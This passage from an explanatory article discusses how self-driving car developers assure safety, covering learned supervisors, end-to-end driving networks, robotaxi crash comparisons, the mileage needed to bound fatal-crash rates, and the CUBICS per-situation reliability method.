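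A learned supervisor can be useful without being qualified, for example if it is only allowed to make the car more cautious than a qualified supervisor already requires. If it misses a hazard, the car keeps all the protection the safety case relies on. Developers can't count the hazards it catches in the safety case, but they must count the harm from its false alarms. If they want to count the catches too, as Waymo might for its partly learned validation layer, they need evidence of how often the supervisor works when the driving software has failed.

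### The end-to-end alternative

Some developers expect their driving software to become good enough to need less supervision. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building *end-to-end* systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that these companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning.

A single network has two advantages over a conventional chain of perception and planning software. In the chain, the perception software reports a pedestrian only if the evidence passes a threshold, so the planner never receives weaker evidence. A single network can use that evidence to slow the vehicle. It can also learn from examples how to drive behind a police car weaving across a motorway, a situation for which engineers may never write a rule.

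The supervisor's own mistakes can also cause crashes. In the earlier example, 1 hard stop in 1,000 led to a collision, and half of the dangerous errors would have caused a crash. Braking hard on every alarm therefore prevents more crashes than it causes only if more than 1 alarm in 500 is real. As the driving model improves, it makes fewer dangerous errors, so a smaller share of alarms are real. Beyond some point, a supervisor that has not improved too makes the car more dangerous.

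Waymo says it has tried end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems alone are "not able to meet our safety bar" at the scale of Waymo's service, because even the best models hallucinate and a car can't undo a mistake and try again. He also argued that better AI can't fully compensate for missing sensors, a criticism aimed at Tesla's reliance on cameras.

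Thirumalai gave no failure rates, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo is promoting favour a company with years of test data. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because developers can put a supervisor around an end-to-end model, as NVIDIA says it does. The important question is how often the model still makes a dangerous error, but at this level of performance such errors are so rare that they are hard to count.

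### What the crash comparisons show

The best outside figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, which found that Waymo's robotaxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Waymo itself reports a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Engadget also reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, so one company's results don't carry over to another.

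The two Waymo figures can both be right because they count different crashes. Minor bumps and crashes with serious injuries have different causes, and a car that drives carefully may still be hit from behind at low speed. The comparison with humans also depends on which drivers are included, since people on rural roads at night crash differently from people in the centre of Phoenix. Many human drivers also never report minor crashes to the police.

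Serious crashes are rare, so the larger percentage is less certain than it looks. In an invented example, human drivers would have had 50 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 3, a reduction of 94%. A long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes could produce 3 by chance, so the true reduction could be as high as 99% or as low as 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

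A crash record covers the whole service, including the supervisor, the remote staff and the decision to stay off flooded roads, so it can't show how much the supervisor contributed. It also leaves out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. Waymo's closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, for example, would not appear in a crash comparison, because the company reported no collisions.

### How many miles it takes

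For the worst outcomes, a fleet may have had no events at all. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

To show that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Each crash raises the requirement:

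| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show at most 1 per 100 million |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A car with a true rate of 1 fatal crash in 200 million miles, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, cite the best-known work on this problem, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), and conclude that mileage alone is an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes. However, Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles, so a large fleet can now drive that far.

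The bigger problem is that the car's software changes before the fleet has driven enough miles. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and so needs 60 weeks to reach 300 million. If the company replaces the software every six weeks, each version covers only 30 million miles, and a clean record bounds its rate at 10 per 100 million miles, which is ten times too high. Developers can count earlier miles only if they have reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

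New roads have a similar effect. If only 10 million of a fleet's 200 million miles were on freeways, a record with no events puts an upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles on the freeway rate. The formula also assumes that events are independent, but Waymo's closed-lane incidents came in clusters. A long record collected before an unfamiliar road layout appears may therefore give little warning of incidents there.

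Testing the learned component and its supervisor separately does not save miles if the fleet has to collect the component's errors by driving. Suppose the component makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles and the supervisor misses 1 in 1,000 of these errors. The system then fails once per 100 million miles, which is the target. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that the supervisor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 of the component's errors without a miss. At one error per 100,000 miles, the fleet has to drive 300 million miles to collect them, as many as it would need to test the two together.

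A supervisor therefore shortens the road test only if there is other evidence about the supervisor, such as a proof or a test on 3,000 realistic errors in simulation. Engineers need the safety argument to establish what the road record is too short to show, and they can use the road record to find wrong assumptions in the argument.

Waymo combines them in this way. According to its *Safe to Deploy*, the company checks twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. It then uses results from the road to check its predictions. Outsiders can read the published criteria, but they would need the underlying evidence to judge whether the cars meet them. The closed-lane incidents show that a company with such a process can still overlook a hazard.

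### Estimating failures one situation at a time

Herd and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS and the Technical University of Munich propose getting more evidence from field data by running a learned component either in *shadow mode*, where its output doesn't affect the car, or inside a safety envelope that limits what it can do. The component can then fail many times without hurting anyone, and each failure counts as evidence. A supervisor good enough to protect the car during this period could therefore help produce the data needed for the component's own safety case.

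Their method, CUBICS, divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night or fog at dawn, and estimates the component's reliability in each. For *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated chance of success is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2),

which is the same kind of formula that ReSonAte uses for its barriers. Alongside it, CUBICS reports an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. With no data at all, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

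The car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to clear weather and 20% to fog when the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing one situation, but it pulls the two estimated miss rates toward each other. Suppose the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, and both conditions are equally common. If the car always assigns 80% to the true situation and 20% to the other, the estimates settle at 43% for clear weather and 67% for fog, and collecting more data does not correct them.

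Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with known failure rates in eight situations. Over 5,000 cycles the estimates converged on the true rates, and they were more certain for common situations than for rare ones. The researchers then trained a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on a public driving dataset and counted how many of the people in 10,000 other images it found:

| Situation | People found | Estimated chance | Uncertainty |
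| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detector found fewer than a quarter of the people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure of 65% does not show. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates for each situation, weighted by how often it occurred, they got the same 65% but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from having little data on some situations and from not knowing exactly how common each one is.

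Detection in the foggy case is worse than they suggest when they list it as an example of performance that looks adequate but needs more testing. If the 22 people are independent cases, the true detection rate is probably between 10% and 44%, and even 44% is well below the average. A developer already has reason to keep the car off the road in such fog, or to slow it down. However, the 22 people may have appeared in only a few images, which would make the range wider.

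Separate estimates also let developers calculate an average for new roads, which a single overall figure doesn't allow. If a robotaxi service moved to a city where a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians took place in fog at dawn or dusk, its developers could work out a new average of about 61% before the first trip.

The method gives old and new evidence equal weight, so after a software update its estimates could still describe the previous detector. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that the number of situations grows very quickly with each added condition. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. The method also counts every missed person equally, although missing someone ten metres ahead matters far more than missing a distant figure on the pavement.

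The real-image test used pictures in which people had marked every pedestrian. On the road, a car that misses a pedestrian usually has no record of the miss unless an independent sensor detects the person or someone reviews the recording. If that sensor has the same blind spot as the network, the miss is either absent from the data or counted as a success.

The estimates also depend on how engineers categorize driving conditions. If they sort a fleet's data only by weather and light, a police traffic break in clear daytime weather is counted under "clear day". The car could mishandle every such break, and the estimate for clear days would barely change.
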